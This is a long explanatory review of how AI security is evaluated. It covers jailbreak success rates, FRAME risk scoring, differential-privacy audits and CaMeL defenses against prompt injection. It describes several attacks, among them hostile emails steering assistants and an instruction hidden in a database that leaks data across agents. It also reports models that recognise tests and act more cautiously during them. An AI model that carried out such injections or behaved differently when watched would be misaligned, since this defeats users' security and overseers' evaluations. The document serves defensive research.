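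Testers should measure both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, instead of calculating one from the other. When Fable 5.1 was operating a computer as an agent, two of Shade's 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, or 0.07 percent. Those two were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios, or about 14 percent.

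An average can also understate the risk because attackers don't pick their messages at random. They look for one that works and reuse it. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it, without choosing a particular victim.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Of 328 test prompts, only four, or 1.2 percent, produced a response that the judge rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of them. An attacker who knew that prompt could expect it to work about half the time. Testers who find a successful attack should run it many more times and report how often it works, along with the average success rate across all their attempts.

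Defenders have some advantages that these rates leave out. A person sending hundreds of hostile emails may attract attention, and a company that notices a reused message can block it.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, comparisons of attack success rates are often meaningless, which matters if the email assistant's owner wants to use published rates to choose a model. For a comparison to be sound, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, which normally means the same threat model (the attacker's goals, access and resources) and the same criterion for success. The measurements must also be valid, with test prompts that represent the attacker's goals and a judge that applies the success criterion accurately.

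The paper's main example is an earlier study of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, a language model from Meta. One method varies the settings that control the randomness of the model's answers, and its reported success rate was 89 percent. The other adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request, and its reported success rate was 31 percent. But the first method generated 392 responses to each request and used a program to pick the most promising, while the second generated one. If a request has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful response on each try, it has about a 98 percent chance of producing at least one in 392 independent tries. The paper compares this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

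To test the effect of repetition alone, the researchers took 160 requests from another study and sent each one unmodified to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness set high. For 83 percent of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88 percent on that model. The two figures come from different judges, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent effectiveness can come from repeated attempts.

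Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the researchers judged that answering would clearly do so in only one case. A tester would make the same mistake with the email assistant by recording a leak when it gave out the company's opening hours.

A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both systems. If α is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

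α × (share of real successes flagged) + (1 − α) × (share of failures flagged)

The paper describes a hypothetical case in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. On the first system, most of the judge's errors are false alarms, and the reported failure rate is 60 percent. On the second, most are misses, and the reported rate is 46 percent. A buyer would think the second system was clearly safer, though both are equally vulnerable. In a real example, a jailbreak's measured success rate was 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 percent against Claude Haiku when the judge was based on written rules. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the order reversed, with 36 percent for Sonnet and 64 percent for Haiku.

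Changing the attacker can also reverse a ranking. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the first version of Shade, with 2.68 percent of attacks succeeding compared with 9.26 percent for Fable 5.1. Against the stronger version, Fable 5.1 did better, with 56.87 percent of attacks succeeding compared with 90.93 percent for Opus 5.

The Fable 5.1 figures also do not measure that model alone. Anthropic's safety filters redirected most of the requests in these tests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through that older model. The figures are still useful to customers whose requests will be redirected in the same way. The absence of successful attacks through Fable 5.1 itself does not prove that it is secure, because the filters may have redirected the most dangerous requests.

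Even when everything else matches, chance can also hide a difference between two systems. Kaur calculates that if one system fails 1 percent of the time and another 0.5 percent, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* does not apply these demands to red teaming that only aims to find examples of bad behavior, which it calls a type of "existence proof." A tester who has extracted a customer's address from the email assistant doesn't need to know how often the attack works to justify fixing the flaw.

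### Models that behave differently when tested

A null result is weaker evidence if the model is more careful during tests than in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether six open-weight models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. They built a score from the difference in each model's internal activity between paired prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used the score to separate real conversations from questions in a test of honesty. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, the result was above 0.7 for every model at the layer that worked best for that model.

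At least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs gave no sign that the model had noticed a test, so testers who search the outputs for such signs may find none even when the model has detected the difference between a test and a real conversation. However, the score may partly reflect differences in subject and style between real conversations and test questions. The experiment also did not show that the models resisted attacks better when they detected a test.

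The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to do so, which proves that the problem is possible. It also cites a finding that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models had, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because it mentioned being tested so often. That assessment concerned the model's own conduct, not its resistance to attackers.

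Test awareness could also make a system look worse than it is. For its report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words on conversations that its monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. In some of them, the model complied even though its internal activity indicated that it was treating the setting as a fake designed to test whether it would refuse. An attack that succeeds in an obvious simulation might therefore fail against the real product.

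Running more prompts doesn't solve this problem. If a model becomes cautious whenever it detects a test, thousands of recognizable test prompts may all fail for that reason. Kaur argues that the extra prompts then add little information. A positive control may not reveal the problem, because the control might not change its behavior during tests. The email assistant's testers can at least make the test harder to recognize by attacking a full copy of the product that contains realistic customer records, and by mixing the hostile emails with ordinary ones.

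### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red teaming as "a panacea for every possible risk" verges on security theater, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They were criticizing the use of the term to satisfy regulators and the public. They considered the tests themselves "necessary but perhaps insufficient." *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly describes red teaming as a small part of a more complete set of tools.

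Some of the researchers' findings support the charge that the exercises were for show. All six exercises they examined uncovered problematic behavior, but none led the company to withhold the model, and only three resulted in published examples. The companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked. These findings don't prove the charge, because a company can reasonably release a model after repairing it, and the researchers could see only what was public. In all six cases, red teaming also revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

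The charge also applies less to security testing than to some other red teaming. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody disputes, such as leaks of private information. An attack on the email assistant involves the second kind of harm. Testers can usually agree on whether a leak happened, though they may disagree about how serious it is.

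Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, accept that red teaming isn't a complete solution. They try to address the complaint that in-house teams overlook too much by involving the public, and describe exercises of this kind, one of which enrolled 457 people. By Kaur's reasoning, a crowd could supply many independent campaigns, which one company's red team can't easily do. But the participants would have to work separately and have enough skill to break a positive control.

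Kaur rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless, because anyone can calculate what a null result is worth if the company publishes the necessary numbers. Few companies do. In a preliminary review of nine AI developers' disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. A company that found no leaks in its email assistant could help customers make this calculation by reporting that five teams worked separately for two weeks each, and that all five broke a weakened copy but none broke the real one.

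## Can the likelihood of an attack be estimated without attempting it?

A red team that extracts a customer's record from the email assistant has learned that the attack can work, but not whether a criminal will ever try it. The testers tried it because the company paid them to. The likelihood that Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted red teams to help assess therefore has two parts:

likelihood = chance that someone attempts the attack × chance that the attempt succeeds

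If there is a 20 percent chance that a criminal will try to extract records this year, and a 50 percent chance that the attempt will work, the likelihood of a successful extraction is 10 percent. Red teaming provides evidence about whether an attempt would work. To estimate the chance of an attempt, the company needs evidence about attackers, such as what they have done to similar systems and what they would gain from this one.

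The two numbers affect each other. Criminals tend to choose the easiest method that gets them what they want, so a company that makes an attack harder will probably also see fewer attempts.

### What do attackers actually do?

Incident records can't be used to calculate a rate of attempted attacks, because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported and don't show how many systems went unattacked. The best-known collection, MITRE ATLAS, describes attackers' techniques along with example cases. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced its forerunner. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) studied 89 attack scenarios that they call real-world. By their count, 15 came from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports) and 13 from the research literature,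 which adds up to 88 rather than 89.

Many of the recorded cases were not crimes either. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined eight cases, mostly from ATLAS, and found that the supposedly real-world ones often were not malicious attacks on an unwilling organization. In one, researchers worked out which pieces of text made the Cylance antivirus program treat a file as harmless, and added them to malware. The researchers had reported the flaw to the company, and although criminals would have good reason to exploit it, there may be no confirmed case of them doing so.

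In another example, academics copied a commercial translation service for one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues argue that a thief would have to repeat this more than 5,000 times to copy the whole product, and would do better to build a new one. Their argument might not apply to a thief who wanted only one pair.

They also left out attacks that people carried out without algorithms, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. Tay's attackers were real and malicious, and they only needed to write to it. Attacking the email assistant also requires only writing to it.

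Many research attacks on classifiers use gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would shift the model's output. Computing them exactly requires the model's internal values. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing-website detector, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that defenders had known about for decades.

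This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because an attack that made the detector confidently classify a phishing page as safe would not have appeared among the uncertain cases. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it adds little because it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for this claim.

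Apruzzese and colleagues also found that research often tests a model alone, while attackers face a whole system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, the first of which are meant to block attackers who send large numbers of test messages. An attacker gets no immediate verdict and has to get past every layer.

Researchers also tend to measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries to the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so using fewer queries may have taken the winners more of their own time. None of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed measured the time attackers spent, and only three gave any cost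 in dollars.

These findings should not reassure the email assistant's owner. Prompt injection takes an email account and some patience, without the special access and mathematics that gradient attacks require. If criminals prefer simple methods, prompt injection should appeal to them.

### How often do attackers have an opportunity?

An attacker also needs access, and developers can usually say who has it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems. Only 4.1 percent reported giving outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, in which the attacker submits inputs and can see the model's internal values. The figure was 34.6 percent for black-box evasion, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model.

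Research often assumed more than this. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in one review, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data. Fewer than 11 percent of the practitioners took that much of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Eight of 11 black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8 percent of practitioners reported a query limit in that range. Such attacks would also work on systems with a higher limit or none, so this second mismatch is smaller than the 4.8 percent figure suggests. About 29 percent of the practitioners allowed at least 100 queries.

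Attackers may also have routes that these figures miss. Almost half of the practitioners adapted models from third parties, and an attacker could plant a backdoor in such a model before it reached them. The answers cover only the kinds of access that practitioners knew about. Grosse and colleagues also did not survey people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so the email assistant's builders might not have qualified.

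### Can a company measure attempts?

Raff and colleagues show why the rate of attempts matters, using the example of a company that could replace its classifier with one that resists attacks but makes more ordinary mistakes. Let *A* be the accuracy of the present model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by switching. Assume that every attack fools the present model, that the new one handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, switching is worthwhile only if

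*z* < *A* × *p*

If the current model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the company should accept a drop in accuracy of at most 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit is about 0.01 points. The company could accept a larger drop if a successful attack would harm it much more than an ordinary error.

*p* is hard to estimate. Raff and colleagues used their own judgment to assign values such as "low" and "approximately zero". They put poisoning near zero, although the organizations interviewed for the 2020 paper feared it more than any other attack.

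Once a product is in use, its owner can get a better estimate by checking a random sample of inputs, as Raff and colleagues also recommend. If employees read 3,000 randomly chosen emails and find no attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the share of emails that are attacks. For a company that receives 10,000 emails a day, that could still mean up to ten attacks a day. The red team can add a few hostile emails to the sample to test whether the employees notice them. But the estimate describes only the past, and attempts could rise suddenly if somebody published a method that worked.

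### FRAME: a risk score from a questionnaire

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) provides the best example of estimating an attack's likelihood without a red team. The owner of a machine-learning system answers 33 questions, and software gives each attack on a long list a risk score from 0 to 10. Eleven questions cover how bad particular outcomes would be, 18 cover how easy the system would be for a chosen attacker to attack, and four cover the model. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the system, so the owner needs to understand the system but not the attacks.

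The list has no entry for prompt injection, so FRAME would miss the main threat to the email assistant. Suppose instead that the company puts a spam filter in front of the assistant, and a stranger keeps rewording a message until it gets through. The numbers in this example are invented.

FRAME first converts the owner's answers into scores between 0 and 1 and multiplies the ones that matter for the attack:

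*F* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ

Four answers matter here: the stranger can easily send emails (1), the company has not designed the filter's inputs by hand (1), it makes only basic checks on incoming data (0.5), and the stranger learns little from each attempt (0.2). Multiplying the four scores gives 0.1.

The software then places this result on a logarithmic scale between the least and most feasible attacks on the same system:

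feasibility = (ln *F* − ln *F*min) / (ln *F*max − ln *F*min)

If those two attacks have products of 0.0008 and 0.5, the feasibility is 0.75. (FRAME adds a tiny number to each product to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.)

Next comes the success rate, which FRAME takes from published research. If no published attack matches exactly, it averages groups of less similar ones and gives closer matches more weight:

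success rate = (*w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Here *B* is the average success rate in a group and *w* is the group's weight. For example, if attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time on similar filters (weight 2) and 90 percent of the time on other text classifiers (weight 1), the estimate is 70 percent.

Multiplying feasibility by the success rate gives a likelihood *L* of 0.525. FRAME does this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as altering a road sign to mislead a car, and combines the two:

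*L* = 1 − (1 − *L*digital)(1 − *L*physical)

Nobody can attack a spam filter physically, so *L* stays at 0.525. The risk score is then

*S* = 10 × *L* × *I*

where *I* is the impact. FRAME also sets the score to zero if the attack needs something the system does not provide, such as confidence scores.

### An apparent misprint in the impact formula

The paper's fifth equation calculates impact from the severity ratings *s* that the owner gave to each possible consequence:

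*I* = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

As printed, the equation gives the wrong result, because the risk score falls as the damage rises. If the owner rates the damage from hostile mail at 0.8, *I* is 0.2 and the risk score is 1.05. If the owner rates the damage at 0.2, the score is 4.2. Yet according to the text below the equation, impact increases with the number and severity of the consequences.

Shapira and colleagues almost certainly meant one minus the product:

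*I* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

With this formula, a severity of 0.8 gives a score of 4.2, and adding a second consequence raises the impact. The equation that combines digital and physical attacks has the same form. The published rankings also fit the correction, since attacks that owners considered serious generally ranked high. But the owners' answers are confidential, so readers cannot recalculate the scores to check which formula the software used.

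A second problem is how FRAME updates a score after the owner adds a defense. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against systems with that defense, but the old score already includes a success rate. Suppose the spam filter's owner adds a useless defense that leaves the success rate at 70 percent. The score should stay at 4.2, but this method would reduce it to 2.94. To correct this, FRAME would have to replace the old success rate with the new one.

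The most feasible attack on any system gets a feasibility score of 1, even if the system's protections make that attack very hard. Owners can therefore use the scores to rank attacks on one system, but should not read them as probabilities or use them to compare the safety of two systems.

### How good are the borrowed success rates?

The researchers used ChatGPT-4o to extract success rates from papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. They checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. They do not report which details were wrong, so the errors could be in the success rates, which would distort the risk score, or in details that do not affect it, such as the publication year.

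Computer vision accounts for 56 percent of the publications and cybersecurity for 21 percent. During the peak years of vision research, there were ten times as many papers on vision as on language. The owner of a system that reads text is therefore more likely to get an estimate based on attacks on rather different systems.

Published rates may also be too high, since researchers have more reason to publish attacks that work. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* describes recent studies that reported success rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries. It tested such attacks directly on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than the research had suggested. Raff and colleagues cite a similar gap, with success rates of 33 percent or less when attackers had imperfect knowledge of a realistic system and 100 percent when they had full knowledge.

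FRAME lets an owner estimate an attack's chance of success without attacking the system, but the estimate still depends on attacks that other people made on other systems. It also leaves out the likelihood that anyone will try. The owner names an attacker, and the score is calculated as if that attacker will make the attempt.

### Does agreement with experts show that the scores are right?

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems: a scorer of product reviews, an email malware detector, a program that steers mobile-network traffic, an image ranker for an online shop, a controller of satellite beams and a product search filter. Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, and in all six cases they then agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three experts in attacks on machine learning also discussed each ranking and gave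 it a joint rating. The average rating for overall accuracy was 9 out of 10, and the lowest was 8.

The owners' agreement is weak evidence, because their answers helped produce the rankings. An owner who rates wrong outputs as disastrous will see attacks that cause them ranked near the top, and will find that ranking sensible.

The experts had not filled in the questionnaires, so their opinion is stronger evidence. But they saw FRAME's ranking before giving that opinion, and it is easier to accept a plausible list than to produce the same one independently. A better test would have them rank the attacks first, or would also show them a shuffled list to see whether they rated it lower.

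Even that would show only that FRAME reproduces expert judgment, which could be useful to a company with no expert. Researchers would have to attack the six systems and compare the results with the rankings to find out whether the scores predict successful attacks, and follow many systems for years to find out whether they predict real incidents. The paper reports neither test. The experts did notice that the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attacker could send before somebody noticed, which affects likelihood.

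### Should likelihood set priorities?

Because likelihood is so hard to estimate, a company may prefer to follow Microsoft's 2026 advice to set priorities by impact and use likelihood only to choose the response. A team can rely on people to review and escalate rare but severe failures, but frequent failures need automatic controls. When there is pressure to dismiss a severe risk as "unlikely", Microsoft advises looking at it more closely.

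Microsoft's argument depends on how often a product is used. If a product fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day, and employees could review that many cases by hand. At 1,000 uses a day, the same product would fail about once in three years.

This is a good argument against ignoring rare failures, but a weaker one against multiplying impact by likelihood. Suppose a leak costs $100,000 and happens once in a million uses, while a wrong answer about opening hours costs $1 and happens once in a hundred. The expected cost per use is 10 cents for the leak and 1 cent for the wrong answer. At ten million uses a day, the expected daily costs are $1 million and $100,000, so the leak ranks higher both per use and per day. Teams go wrong when they label the leak "low likelihood" without considering how many uses there will be.

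Uncertainty about the likelihood is a better reason to put impact first. If the true rate of leaks were one in 100 million, the expected cost per use would fall to a tenth of a cent and the order would reverse. Few companies could tell those two rates apart by testing. Attackers also reuse whatever works, so the rate in ordinary use may not predict the rate under attack. Developers can use the assistant's permissions to work out, with much more confidence, the most an attacker could obtain.

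Impact alone is not always enough to set priorities. A stranger's email and a bribed database administrator might both expose every customer's record, and a company with one security engineer has to decide which to work on first. To choose, it needs only a rough idea of which attack is more likely, and it can get that from incident records and a list of who has access before anyone attacks the system.

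## When is a proof or a record stronger evidence than an attack?

A red team can try only the attacks it thinks of, while a proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, provided its assumptions hold for the system the company runs. Developers have such proofs for only a few security questions. For some others, such as whether somebody tampered with a model before the company bought it, a reviewer may learn more from a record of the model's origin than from testing.

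### How differential privacy limits membership inference

Suppose again that the company trained the email assistant's model on old customer letters, and a reviewer asks whether an outsider could work out that a particular letter was among them. If the developers trained the model with differential privacy, they can give a limit on how well any membership inference attack could work.

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record changes the chances of getting any of them only slightly. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ by one record and any set *S* of possible models,

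P(model in *S*, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in *S*, trained without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two data sets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means that one record has less influence. The other number, δ (delta), is a small allowance, such as 1 in 100,000.

Now let *S* be all the models for which some attack would answer "yes, that letter was in the training data." The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, the chance that it says yes when the letter was there. The probability on the right is its false-positive rate, the chance that it says yes when the letter was not there. So

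true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This argument doesn't depend on how the attack works, so the limit also applies to attackers much more skilled than the company's red team.

A tester can use the same formula in reverse to find a lower bound on ε. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 30 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If δ is close to zero and the tester ignores sampling error, e^ε must be at least 30, so ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A claim by the developers that ε is 2 would then be false, because it would allow a true-positive rate of at most about 7.4 percent. If the attack had done no better than guessing, the claim could still be false because a better attack might exist, so the upper bound on leakage has to come from the proof.

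A correct proof of differential privacy can guarantee very little. At an ε of 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula puts no useful limit on the true-positive rate of an attack with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The limit becomes useful only when the false-positive rate is below about 0.03 percent. A reviewer should therefore ask for the values of ε and δ, because "we used differential privacy" could describe a strong guarantee or almost none.

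The reviewer should also ask what counts as one record. If each letter counts as one record, a customer who wrote ten letters has weaker protection, because the ε for all ten together can be ten times as large. The guarantee covers only the training data, so it does not stop the assistant from revealing a record that it looks up in the customer database while writing a reply.

### When the program doesn't match the proof

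The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which changes the model in many small steps. At each step, the program calculates how each training example would change the model, caps the size of that change, sums the capped changes and adds random noise. The proof derives ε from the cap, the amount of noise and the number of steps, among other settings. If a programmer adds too little noise by mistake, the model will look normal and probably be more accurate, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

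In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) found a mistake of this kind in the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers reported 98.9 percent accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.21 and a δ of 1 in 100,000. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard set of digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one deliberately mislabeled image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the mislabeled image if its error on that image was below a threshold.

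The attack correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained on the image and wrongly flagged 174 of those trained without it. At that false-positive rate, the claimed guarantee allows a true-positive rate of about 0.22 percent, but the attack achieved 4.9 percent. After a generous allowance for sampling error, the auditors concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The code underestimated how much one example could affect each step by a factor equal to the number of examples it processed together. That number was 4,096 in this experiment, so the code added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed. The method's developers acknowledged the error and began correcting it. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other projects with very similar mistakes. They also calculated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the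 claim with 99 percent confidence.

Training a large language model 1,000 times for an audit is too expensive, so researchers have developed audits that need only one training run. The auditor tries to guess which of a known set of candidate records the model was trained on. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines the limits of these audits, which can measure a different amount of leakage from the true amount.

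The gap can be large enough to hide a serious error. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tested audits on three errors planted in DP-SGD and modeled on real ones, which raised ε from the claimed 8 to between 12.12 and 21.98. The paper's new audit caught all three, one earlier audit caught two, and another caught none. Developers using the weakest audit could have reported a clean result for all three faulty versions, even though each broke its privacy guarantee. Planting known errors is a positive control, and a reviewer should ask whether an auditor has tried one.

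Even code that does what its developers intended can leak more than they expect if the standard analysis doesn't quite describe the procedure. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) reports audits of single training steps in four published methods, three of which use a popular software library from Meta. The measured leakage could exceed the guarantee that developers usually assume. The researchers had to use small data sets because auditing a realistic model this precisely would take too much computing power. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) notes that modern private algorithms chain together many components, so an auditor who sees only the inputs and outputs may struggle to test them. It proposes a kind of privacy debugger that developers would use while writing the software.

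An audit that finds a working attack outweighs a proof, because it shows that the program lacks the property the developers claimed. An audit that finds none is much weaker evidence than a proof, but it is still a useful check that the program matches what was proved.

### How CaMeL restricts what hostile text can do

Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model will ignore instructions in a stranger's email, but designers can prove properties of the software around the model. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed two years earlier, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text.

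Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The work proceeds as follows:

- A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the address extracted, and sends the reminder.
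- A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
- Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's policies. One policy might be to send mail only to trusted addresses and to ask the user about any others.

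The labels are necessary because separating the two models doesn't stop every attack. A hostile email can't add a step to the program, but it can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the program would then send the reminder to the attacker. The interpreter can prevent this because the label shows that the address came from an untrusted email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text may affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but can't create a new one. This holds even if the quarantined model treats everything it reads as true, so it doesn't depend on the attack success rates a red team would measure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked analysis of the two-model pattern, in which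 hostile text can't add a tool call. The analysis also shows that data can still leak if the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply the plan was already going to send.

The company would have to adapt CaMeL for its email assistant, because the person making the request is a stranger. The planner could work from the company's standing instructions, and only the quarantined model would read the incoming message. A hostile message then couldn't add a search to the plan, but it could supply another customer's name for a search already in it. The company would need a policy restricting the search to an identity confirmed by its login system.

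### What does the protection cost?

Policies strict enough to stop attacks also stop a lot of ordinary work. For *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. With GPT-5.2 as the model, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 with them off and 18 with them on. No attack succeeded in any run that finished with the policies on.

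Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers put the margin of error on the 18 successes at almost 27 percentage points either way. The two models also stay separate when the policies are turned off, so the comparison measures only the policies' effect on task completion. But a test on the whole benchmark gave a similar result. According to *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The SecureClaw researchers had adapted CaMeL to fit their setup, which may have affected its score.

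Some of the lost tasks are impossible under any strict policy. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, the payment has to depend on the file's contents, which are untrusted. An owner can let the user approve each such payment, but CaMeL's developers acknowledge that people who see too many approval requests may stop reading them.

CaMeL also greatly reduces the performance of agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because it doesn't let its planner see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for whatever the screen might show. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. With these plans, the agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. The loss may shrink as models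 get better at planning, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that performance losses tended to be smaller for more capable models.

### Which of CaMeL's assumptions still need testing?

CaMeL's interpreter has to track labels correctly, but its developers did not prove that it does, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks. In the first, a program changes a variable only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step and the interpreter leaves the variable marked as public, although its value now reveals the balance. If a later step uses the variable to decide whether to send an email, anyone who sees the email learns the secret. The second leak comes from ordinary code outside the interpreter that reruns a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and with enough reruns an attacker could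 learn all of it. An outsider who can't influence the plan would have trouble setting up either leak, but a careless planner might write the necessary code.

The planner can also remove the protection without making a programming error. One banking task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, the planner wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used. Each attack needed a tool that a normal plan for the task would never have called.

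*AutoDojo* found a similar weakness across many defenses. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content required. The email assistant's task is worryingly close to this, because it has to deal with whatever customers write.

Because the plan is a program, software can check it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts each plan into a finite set of states and checks rules on every path through it, such as one against disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and tries again. A red team might never trigger the path that breaks the rule. However, the method can reject safe plans, because it considers paths through loops that the program would never take.

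Like CaMeL, CaMeLoT assumes that the user's request, the system's instructions and the output of some tools are trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this assumption can fail when agents work together. In their experiment, one agent coordinated two others, which searched a database and sent notifications, and each of the three had its own CaMeL protection. A user asked the agents to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

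The database agent and the coordinator both treated the hidden instruction as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated everything in the request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner read the attacker's instruction and added an email to the plan. The researchers also proved that, under a mild assumption, any system of this type with more than one agent and an untrusted data source breaks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it on its own.

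The flaw was easier to find by following the data from one agent to the next than by counting successful attacks on a benchmark. On the researchers' own set of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL protection for each agent. The rate fell only slightly further, to 0.0 percent, when they passed untrusted data between agents through a separate channel.

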